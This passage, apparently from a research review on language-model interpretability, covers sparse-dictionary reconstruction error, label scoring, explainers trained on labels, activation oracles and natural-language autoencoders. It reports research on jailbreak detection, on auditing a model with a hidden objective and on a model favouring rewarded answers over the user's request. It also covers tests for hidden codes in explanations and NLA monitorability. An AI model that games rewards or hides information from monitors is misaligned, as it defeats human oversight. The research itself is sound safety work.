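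The third measure is the least precise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues note that this figure is the own judgement of Lindsey's team, who call it difficult to quantify.

A graph can fail to explain an answer even when it has few error nodes, because the method freezes attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that a unit marking the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model identified that option as correct.

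In other cases, the error nodes hide nearly everything. In one example, the model refused a prompt that asked, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, since the text is so unlike what the transcoder was trained on. But the failure matters because people who want to get round a model's safeguards have a reason to write unusual text.

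### What happens without the error nodes

If the errors were harmless noise, removing them should change little. Marks and colleagues tested this with circuits built from SAE units. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits and limited their performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". The team measured a circuit's faithfulness:

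F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

When the team averaged out the residual-stream error nodes on the last word in all but the last two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. With those errors still averaged out, restoring the normal activities of the 25 most important units in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error's effect therefore seems to go through units that the later dictionaries contain. An explainer could detect those units firing, but not the earlier steps that made them fire.

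Later layers might instead fail simply because a pure reconstruction is unlike their normal input. But replacing the error from one prompt with the error from a prompt whose subject had the opposite number ("girl" for "girls") pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must contain something specific to the prompt. Both explanations could be partly right, and this result comes from one grammatical task in one small model.

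The project also found that average faithfulness can mislead. One circuit with about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.83, but prompts where the full model was unsure had inflated this figure. On prompts where the model was confident, the circuit averaged 0.53. It worked on about half of these and failed almost completely on the rest.

### Large directions that do nothing

An error in the wrong place can matter a lot, and a dictionary can also use many units to represent something that barely matters. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. The paper compares an ordinary dictionary with one trained to preserve the model's output and later activations, and maps the units of both by the similarity of their directions. One region of the map held 593 units from the ordinary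 dictionary and only 2 from the other. These units had no obvious theme, but they all pointed partly away from the direction along which the activations vary most.

This direction varies so much mainly because the first token of any text has an extreme value along it. To see whether it matters elsewhere, the team replaced the value at every later token with one from an unrelated text. The model's output probabilities changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01 (0 means no change), the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance.

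The ordinary dictionary reproduces this direction accurately, because its training loss rewards that. The other dictionary reproduces it almost perfectly at the first token and poorly everywhere else. That is a worse reconstruction when measured by variance, although it loses almost nothing useful to the model. Some of the 593 units were individually interpretable, so they aren't all wasted, but GPT-2 probably needs far fewer.

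On average, larger errors affect the model's predictions more. Engels and colleagues added either the predictable part of the error or the remainder back to the reconstruction, and each improved the model's text predictions roughly in proportion to its size. But each part combines many directions, and these results are averages over ordinary text. The same part can include both an inert direction, like the one in GPT-2, and a small one that determines the output, like the concept components that Gurnee and colleagues swapped.

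### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

Some of the error comes from imperfect training, but theory can also say which features a *perfectly* trained dictionary may leave there. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies a dictionary that minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

with unit directions of length 1 and no encoder to restrict the choice of activities.

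At an optimum, no small change to a unit's activity can lower the loss. One such change is to make the unit respond slightly to a feature missing from the dictionary. If the unit's direction overlaps with the feature's, this improves the reconstruction but also increases the penalty. Activities can't go below zero, so the increase in the penalty depends on what the missing feature does while the unit is off.

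Let s be the missing feature's strength minus its average, σ² its variance, and c the cosine similarity between its direction and the unit's. For the feature to stay in the error, Dorrell's condition requires

λ · min(s) / σ² ≤ −c ≤ λ · max(s) / σ²

where the minimum and maximum are over activations on which the unit is off.

Suppose the dictionary has a unit for "dog" but none for a feature that is present in 1% of activations, always with strength 1. Then s is 0.99 when the feature is present and −0.01 otherwise, and σ² is 0.0099. Let λ be 0.1.

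If the missing feature has nothing to do with dogs, both values of s occur while the dog unit is off. The condition then holds for any cosine similarity up to about 0.10. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine similarity of two unrelated directions is usually much closer to zero than that, so the feature can stay in the error indefinitely.

If the missing feature is "labrador", it is never present while the dog unit is off. The minimum and maximum are both −0.01, so the test allows only one cosine similarity, about 0.10. A labrador direction perpendicular to the dog unit fails the test, and the dictionary can lower its loss by adding some of the labrador direction to the dog unit, as in hedging.

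The theory therefore suggests that features unrelated to anything the dictionary has learned are likely to end up in the error. A special case of a known feature is more likely to be mixed into a unit, where it distorts the unit's label. The unrelated feature is probably worse for an auditor, because no label reflects it.

Dorrell's theory also covers dense structure, at least in one dimension. If a quantity is away from its minimum more than half the time, the best dictionary gives it two units pointing in opposite directions, one for high values and one for low. Real dictionaries for Gemma 2 contain such pairs, with units that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens. Dictionaries can therefore represent some dense structure, but each pair uses an active unit on many tokens.

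The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a feature that they allow to stay in the error may still get a unit. They also don't account for the encoder, which restricts real SAEs further. Dorrell checked them on a GPT-2 Small SAE trained on web text. When applied to program code, the SAE broke the condition on errors most clearly for units that respond to whitespace. This suggests that the error contained structure in the code that a better-suited dictionary would have captured. The check needs no labels, so it could be an easy way to find out that a dictionary doesn't suit the text it is used on.

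### Will better training shrink the error?

These omissions are partly a limit of today's dictionaries, and better ones can leave less out. Wider dictionaries find features that narrower ones miss, and the medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues left less unexplained on medical text.

Improving the encoder has helped less. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions but chose the active units for each activation by a step-by-step search, using the same number of units as before. This reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5%, but the remainder barely changed. That is some evidence against the idea that the encoder causes most of the remainder, although a better search can't correct wrong directions. Predicting the error from the SAE reconstructions of the preceding layer, attention block and MLP explained at most about 10% of it. For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues report large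 but diminishing returns from adding units. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

In principle, widening the dictionary could reduce the error much further. Dorrell shows that if the error on any training activation is longer than λ, adding a unit can lower the loss. An ideal dictionary of unlimited width would therefore have no error longer than λ on its training data, which is another reason not to treat 0.186 as a law. However, one way to achieve this is to give every training activation its own unit, which would make the error tiny but reduce the explanation to a list of the training data.

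Engels and colleagues also suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse units, which raises a similar problem. The channel could well absorb much of the predictable error, but someone would then have to explain the channel, and sparse units were adopted because dense codes are hard to read.

The more promising approach is to change what the dictionary is trained to preserve. Braun and colleagues put the reconstruction into GPT-2 Small during training and penalised changes in the model's output instead of the reconstruction error. One version also penalised changes in later layers. They compared three dictionaries for layer 6 that do similar damage to the model's predictions:

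| What training preserves | Average active units | Live units | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The new dictionaries need at most about half as many active units as ordinary ones, and the units of the third kind were at least as interpretable as ordinary units. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The version that preserves only the output also learns different units with each random seed, and it produces activations in the later layers that are quite different from the original model's, so it may reach the right output through a different computation. Preserving later activations as well largely fixes both problems.

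These dictionaries reconstruct the activation itself less accurately, so their FVU is worse, but rejecting them for this would be a mistake because they keep more of what the model uses. Their loss is still an average over ordinary text, so this kind of training does little more to favor learning rare features than ordinary training does.

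## What do explainers learn from a dictionary's labels?

A model trained on a dictionary's labels learns to describe directions in roughly as much detail as the labels do. It can be more accurate than individual labels, because errors that vary from unit to unit partly average out. It receives the activation itself instead of the unit activities, so in principle it could report things that no unit represents, but the closest existing test suggests that it mostly doesn't.

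### How researchers score a label

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts labels for many open dictionaries, which language models wrote from each unit's strongest texts, as in the first section.

Korznikov and colleagues score descriptions in a typical way. For each of 200 random units, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 of the texts that activated the unit most strongly. A second copy of the model then read the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the unit, and guessed which ones did. The score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing gets 0.5. The simulator score, a finer version, is the correlation between a model's predictions of the unit's activity on each token and the real values.

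Generation scoring runs the test in reverse: a model writes new texts from the label, and the scorer checks whether the unit fires on them. The results can disagree sharply with those from prediction. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in Qwen3-4B labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

A rough calculation shows how such a label can still get a good prediction score. The label correctly marks all 50 activating texts, because they all contain "can't". If 10% of the 50 random texts contain some negative contraction, the label is wrong about five of them, so its accuracy across all 100 texts is 95%. The test barely penalises a label for being too broad, because few random texts fit even a broad label. But if a model writes new texts from the label and only one in five contains "can't", the unit fires on only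 20% of them.

Han and colleagues compared both scores in 12 layers across three models, with ten units per layer. Standard labels scored 0.52 to 0.70 on prediction and 0.09 to 0.75 on generation. In their own method, a language model proposes several explanations, writes texts to test each one, and revises the explanations based on the unit's activity. The method raised the generation score in every layer, in one case from 0.12 to 0.67. Ten units is a small sample, so the figures for single layers are noisy.

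### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

A label can pass such tests even if its unit has little to do with the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with one part held at or near its random starting values. In the version that did best, every unit's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its labels scored 0.87 on average (the paper also gives 0.88), compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary.

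Frozen dictionaries also scored about the same as ordinary ones on two other common tests. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 on detecting a named concept with a single unit, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject without changing others.

Units whose directions stay close to a random start can still learn features, so their scores do not show that random units are as interpretable as learned ones. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature that training pulls it towards, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also trained, and it determines when a unit fires, which is what the label describes. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7.

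So a score of 0.9 shows that someone can describe the texts on which a unit fires, but not that the model uses the unit's direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. Their result also suggests a control for the explainers below, which is to train one on the labels of a partly frozen dictionary. If that explainer did as well on new units as one trained on an ordinary dictionary's labels, the second explainer's success would not be evidence that the ordinary dictionary had found the model's features.

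### Training a model on the labels

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to produce labels from directions. Their target was Llama 3.1 8B, for which public dictionaries have about 131,000 units per layer, 32 times the number of dimensions. They insert a unit's direction v into a prompt in place of a word's embedding and ask something like "What does v mean at layer 12?" Training then minimises

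−log p(label | v, layer)

where the label comes from Neuronpedia. The loss rewards reproducing the label, whether or not the label is right.

They tested the explainer on three kinds of vector:

- 1,550 units held out of training, 50 from each layer with labels
- whole activations from ordinary web text
- differences between two activations, from pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of"

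For held-out units, GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar the explainer's description was to the Neuronpedia label. Whole activations and differences have no label, so the team used the simulator score for these, which measures how well a description predicts the match between v and the activation at each token. The main baseline was nearest neighbours, which finds the training unit most similar to v and copies its label. All scores are multiplied by 100.

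| Test set and metric | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Nearest neighbours | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out units, similarity to label | 76.2 | 58.5 | 40.1 | 70.3 |
| Held-out units, simulator | 45.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 40.6 |
| Whole activations, simulator | 49.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Activation differences, simulator | 32.0 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 12.3 |

Readers can compare scores within a row, but not between rows. The 76 is an average rating of similarity to the labels, so an explainer that perfectly copied a wrong label would score 100, while the 50 is a correlation. Even the simulator scores aren't comparable across test sets, because the simulator predicts something different in each. For a whole activation, it predicts which other tokens have similar activations. A vague description such as "punctuation" might score well on that test while leaving out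 nearly everything else the activation represents.

The trained explainer beats nearest neighbours everywhere, so it does more than look up the closest label. But nearest neighbours is a weak baseline for whole activations, because it returns one label where a dictionary would normally use dozens of units. It does worse than the untrained model, which scores 43.3 when the team picks the best of five attempts. Training adds about six points to that score, compared with 36 points of similarity to the labels on held-out units. So most of the explainer's ability to describe whole activations was there before it was trained on any labels.

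### Privileged access

Li and colleagues tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can, which they call privileged access. Their most informative results are for Qwen3-8B, which learned to label Llama's held-out units almost as well as Llama did (70.3 against 76.2). On whole activations, Qwen scored only 21.1, far below nearest neighbours. So an explainer can learn a dictionary's labels well and still do very poorly on the activations that the dictionary is meant to explain, which makes a high score on held-out units poor evidence that the explainer generalises further.

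A model seems to explain another well when the two are similar, even if they aren't the same model. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with very similar activations, explained Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 12.6 on whole activations when it had to learn the mapping between the two models from scratch, but 33.8 when it started with a map already trained to align their activations. For Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-tuned version explained the base model better than the base model explained itself, scoring 57 against 43.

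The team also trained explainers on the results of experiments, which need no dictionary. In one task, they replaced part of the model's activation on one prompt with the activation from another, and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and to what. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama explaining Qwen and 5% for Qwen without this training. This method avoids label errors, but the explainer sees the prompt and can predict partly from that. When the team trained Qwen without showing it the inserted activation, it still got 60%.

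### Inherited gaps or real generalisation?

These results support two readings. The explainer may inherit the dictionary's gaps and label errors, because it has learned only from the labels. Or it may mainly learn the task from the labels, and then be able to describe things the dictionary doesn't cover.

Suppose an explainer trains on the labels of the two units in the first section's dictionary, which point along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and then receives (3, 0, 0.5) or (3, 0, −0.5). These inputs differ but have the same code, so the bound I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; z) no longer applies, and the explainer could describe them differently. But the third coordinate was zero in all its training examples, so training did not teach it to do so. Any correct description of that coordinate has to come from what the language model could already do. In real dictionaries, the units span nearly the whole space,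 so few directions are completely new, but a concept can still be missing from every label.

The best evidence for generalisation is that explainers sometimes beat the labels they trained on. On held-out units, Li and colleagues' explainer had a simulator score of 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the Neuronpedia labels themselves. One of the team's examples is a unit that fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labelled it as technical terms about computation, while the explainer described phrases that express comparison or contrast. When someone checked 100 descriptions that had received a similarity rating of zero, about 44% of the zeros were due to bad or ambiguous labels and only 27% to plain mistakes by the explainer. (The rest involved rating errors and units that fire too rarely to characterise.)

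Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found a larger gain with much less training. They left the language model unchanged and trained only an adapter, which turns a direction h into an input the model can read:

f(h) = αh + b

For Llama 3.1 8B, this adapter has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one for α and 4,096 for b. On Llama 3.3 70B, texts generated from a slightly larger adapter's descriptions activated the right unit 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the original labels. This comparison slightly favours the adapter, because the team picked the best of six descriptions per unit, while the original label was the same all six times. Picking the best from the original label and five paraphrases of it gave 60%. On the smaller Llama, the best adapter only tied with the labels at recognising which existing texts activate a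 unit.

Pepper and colleagues explain the gain by analogy with regression, where a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. Suppose ten similar directions all concern event handling in code, and three of them have unrelated wrong labels. An explainer that learns one rule for all ten will probably describe all of them correctly. But if all ten labels share a mistake, the explainer learns the mistake. Labels written from a unit's strongest examples share several such mistakes, because they leave out the unit's weak activity and its effect on the output. An explainer that is more accurate than its labels has therefore averaged out their noise, but it may still have inherited all of their shared mistakes.

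A test on concepts that no unit covers would separate the two readings. Researchers could list concepts, as Templeton and colleagues did with London boroughs, pick out those without a unit, and use probes to confirm that the activations still distinguish them. If the explainer described these concepts as well as similarly common ones that do have units, it would not be limited to the dictionary's vocabulary. An easier version would be to remove every label about chemistry from the training data and test the explainer on chemistry.

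Pepper and colleagues come closest to this with a test on nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, they took the activation on a prompt like "Tell me about factorials" and subtracted the average over all of them. They then checked whether a description of the resulting direction was closer to the right topic than to any other.

| Adapter for Llama 3.1 8B | Right topic first | Right topic in the top 100 |
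|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.3% | 17% |
| f(h) = αh + b, trained on labels from either of two SAEs | 8–9% | 43–45% |
| f(h) = αh + b, trained on other topics | 79% | 98% |
| Unrestricted linear map, trained on other topics | 94% | 99.6% |

Adapters trained on other topics name an activation's topic most of the time, so the activation clearly contains the topic and the model can put it into words. Adapters trained on SAE labels usually fail to name it, even though they receive the same direction. One of the two SAEs supplied 45,418 labelled units, fewer than the number of topics, so thousands of topics can't have had their own unit in that set.

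This favours inheritance, but it isn't a clean test, because nobody sorted the topics by whether they had a unit and the labels differ in style. The team required each topic description to identify one topic uniquely, while SAE labels are often generic, and one of them ("The assistant should complete a code snippet") applies to 51 units. An adapter that has learned to write generic labels may recognise a topic but describe it too loosely to rank it first. The top-100 figures are consistent with this, since 100 topics out of 50,000 is already a narrow range. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from descriptions that are too general, and some from topics the adapter doesn't recognise.

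Giving the SAE-trained adapter more parameters made the narrowing worse. It predicted held-out labels better, but its share of correctly named topics fell from about 9% to as low as 1%. Conversely, the unrestricted map, which was best at naming topics, described SAE units worse than the untrained model did. An explainer that fits one set of labels closely seems to lose some of the language model's existing ability to describe its activations.

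### Better labels for the same units

Two methods from 2026 try to improve on this by filtering or correcting the labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a unit's direction to a model's activations partway through the network and trains the later layers to write the label. It trains only on Neuronpedia labels that another model judged coherent, specific and well supported by the examples.

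In the best setting, with Gemma 3 27B, the explainer agreed with the reference label for 56% of randomly sampled units whose labels passed the strictest filter. For the first units in the dictionary, agreement was about 80%. These dictionaries use Matryoshka training, which tends to put broadly useful units first, so the explainer seems better at broad units than narrow ones. Agreement also fell in later layers, to about 25% in layer 53 with less training data. Filtering also limits the results, because it excludes units without a clear theme from both training and testing. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a label doesn't make a description correct.

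He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use the unit's real activity to correct the labels. The explainer first learns from Neuronpedia labels and then goes through two further rounds of training:

1. It writes several candidate descriptions of a unit.
2. Another model writes texts to fit each description.
3. The target model reads the texts, and each description's score is the highest activity it produced in the unit.
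4. Training makes the explainer more likely to give the best description and less likely to give a plausible one that scored clearly lower.

In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this raised the generation score to 46%, compared with 21% for the default labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One unit's default label was about web development and coding syntax, and the unit didn't fire at all on the text generated from it. The new description named the programming language Dart and several of its libraries, and the text generated from that description activated the unit strongly. However, scoring by the highest activity may encourage descriptions that list many specific words, since only one needs to activate the unit, and the Dart description reads a bit like a list.

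This fixes labels that misdescribe their units, but it can't add a missing unit. It can't fix absorption either, because a correct description of a general unit would have to leave out the cases where the unit doesn't activate.

### Learning the dictionary as well

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, let the explainer learn its own dictionary. An encoder reads activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A decoder, which is a copy of the model with some trainable additions, sees only those concepts. During the main training, the language model reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder processes the activations on the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The loss is

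−Σ log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}, z)

where s_t is the t-th of those following tokens and z holds the active concepts. This needs no labels. Afterwards, the team freezes the encoder and trains the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user.

The concepts therefore keep what helps predict the next few words, rather than what accounts for the most variance. This seems to help with answering questions, since the decoder did poorly when the team replaced the learned encoder with an ordinary SAE's. But the original bound applies again, and a loss averaged over web text still gives little weight to rare concepts or to plans that affect the text only much later.

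Huang and colleagues tested how the bottleneck affects the decoder's answers by removing it at test time, so that the decoder received the whole activation. They used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions, and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. Whether removing the bottleneck helped depended on the jailbreak. When the jailbreak split the harmful phrase among three characters in a story, the decoder detected the harmful request more than three times as often without the bottleneck, even though it had never trained on whole activations. When the jailbreak presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder did best with the bottleneck, detecting the request 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%.

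More training data helped with both jailbreaks, but the interpretability of the concepts levelled off at about 100 million tokens. With more than 36 million tokens, ordinary SAEs with 50 active units scored higher. SAEs also had more units whose labels directly named a concept the team had added to the activations.

The bottleneck is useful because it lets one check an answer against the active concepts, but this check is only as good as the concepts' labels. When the model refused harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the label of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts, and Huang and colleagues take this as independent support. But the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too. One would have to check how often that happens before counting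 the concept as evidence.

A second case has better support. Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and dates or times appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Meng and colleagues at Transluce, a separate group from the *SAEVerbalizer* team, had earlier suppressed date-related neurons and found that this corrected the error.

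## Does describing the whole activation in plain language remove the limit?

Describing the whole activation in free text removes the fixed list of units, but the explanation can still contain only what the describing model has learned to put into words. The model's usual training also doesn't require its descriptions to be true. The best-studied method leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, and most of the specific details in its explanations are false.

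### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether a review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they replace the vector g at each placeholder with

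g + ‖g‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation. Dividing by ‖v‖ removes the activation's length, so the oracle can't distinguish two activations that point the same way, even if one is twice as long. It does receive the rest, including whatever a dictionary would leave in its reconstruction error.

Training uses about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions an assistant was following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the 1 to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The researchers need to know the right answers, so they use examples whose answers can be determined from the text. To report anything else, the oracle has to generalise beyond its training.

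Oracles do generalise somewhat beyond their training data. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle that had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. They gave it activations from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word either, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

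But an oracle can also receive a concept and fail to name it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that could no longer name a concept after further fine-tuning on it. A simple classifier could still detect the concept inside the oracle, and switching off some of the oracle's middle and later layers restored the right answer. The failing oracles were usually confident in their answers.

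The question can also suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian could just guess. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores of the paper's own oracles by about 10%.

### How a natural-language autoencoder works

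A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows, and each step affects what the explanations can say:

1. **Choosing the activation.** They take the activation at one token in one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1. This excludes other layers, other tokens and the activation's length. The layer matters: in an audit of a model with a hidden objective, an NLA from just before the midpoint mentioned the central concept, while NLAs from a later layer did not.
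2. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. Opus never sees an activation, so the initial vocabulary consists of its guesses, mainly about topic, genre, grammar and the last token.
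3. **Verbalising.** The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation of up to a few hundred tokens, which limits how much it can mention.
4. **Reconstructing.** The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map and offset. It sees only the explanation.
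5. **Updating both models.** The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started model helps keep the text readable.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat many times. If E is the explanation and R(E) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

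‖h − R(E)‖²

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the FVU. It is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after training. A trained NLA therefore also has dark matter, with an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4. This range overlaps with that of large dictionaries, but the models and the scaling of the activations differ too much for a direct comparison. FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more training.

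The loss has the same weakness as a dictionary's. Words about larger parts of the activation receive more reward. Scaled to length 1, the two activations from the first section's example become (0.986, 0, 0.164) and (0.986, 0, −0.164). An explanation that leaves out the third coordinate has a squared error of only 0.027, even though this coordinate determines the model's answer.

FVE is also a poor guide to how useful the explanations are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and tested whether the explanations revealed facts that the activations should contain. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests.

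### What the explanations get right

Several experiments show that the words of an explanation depend on the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs vectors that no text had produced, made by adding and subtracting the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the activations were taken at the word's own token, 80 to 87% of the explanations named the word that completed the analogy, and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbaliser had trained only on single activations, so it can describe at least some combinations that nobody labelled in advance.

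Edited explanations can also change what the target model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the NLA's explanation at the line break mentions "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, and reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and the most common rhymes were "mouse" and "house".

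A second edit is more convincing because the changed word doesn't name the output it produces. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and adding the resulting difference to the activation at a single token, made odd answers much more common. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt.

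The team also compared the explanations with the active units of an SAE and generally found strong agreement. The agreement is hard to measure precisely because the explanations are often more specific than the units. It can also only support claims about concepts that the SAE's dictionary covers.

The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a hidden code, in which ordinary-looking text carries information that a human reader can't see. Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text while FVE increased. To test for a code in the finished NLAs, the team shuffled the explanations' bullet points, paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Rewriting the explanations for coherence or shortening them to a few sentences lowered FVE more, but both changes also remove information.

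*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result with a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrasing an explanation with an outside model moved the reconstruction a median of 2.1% as far as swapping in another activation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so word order matters more than word choice. About 5% of the paraphrases moved it more than 25% as far, and a reader couldn't tell which ones from the text.

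### Why false claims survive training

NLA explanations contain many false statements, called confabulations, about the text the model was reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the rabbit couplet, where an explanation quotes "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appears nowhere in the prompt. Zhang and Turner report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training.

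The loss helps explain why. Suppose the verbaliser adds one word to each explanation, "yes" or "no", to describe the third coordinate. The reconstructor trains on these explanations and learns whatever use of the word gives the smallest error:

| What the verbaliser writes | What the reconstructor learns | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The right word every time | "Yes" means a positive coordinate | 0 |
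| The wrong word every time | "Yes" means a negative coordinate | 0 |
| The right word half the time, at random | To ignore the word | 0.027 |
| Neither word | Nothing about the coordinate | 0.027 |

Training rewards words that vary with the activation, whether or not they are true. A consistently false word works as well as a true one, so the warm start largely determines which one the NLA uses. A random word adds no error, so only the length limit creates pressure to remove it.

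Zhang and Turner tested this by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

They then asked Claude to write false summaries. The NLA warm-started on these summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with an ordinary warm start, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. Even with the ordinary warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. These NLAs were built from a small model and trained on less text than Anthropic used, and their claims are much less accurate than those of the Opus NLA, so the percentages may not apply to Anthropic's NLAs. The experiment still shows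 that an NLA can reach a high FVE with explanations that are almost entirely false.

This is partly because some statements matter much more than others. Claude usually quoted the last token correctly even when asked to write falsehoods. An NLA warm-started only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

False details can also carry information. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, reports that the text didn't support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations. Replacing these with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. The reconstructor might use a wrong name as a sign that the text contains a man's name. Paraphrasing tests can miss this information because a paraphrase normally keeps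 the names.

The post's author then added a reward for names and numbers that occur in the original text. The share of such details that were found in it rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. This is an easy improvement, but it only works for claims that someone can look up in the text, which excludes claims about what the model intends.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens. On average, true claims recur more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy for checking individual claims.

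### Identifying an activation without excluding false accounts

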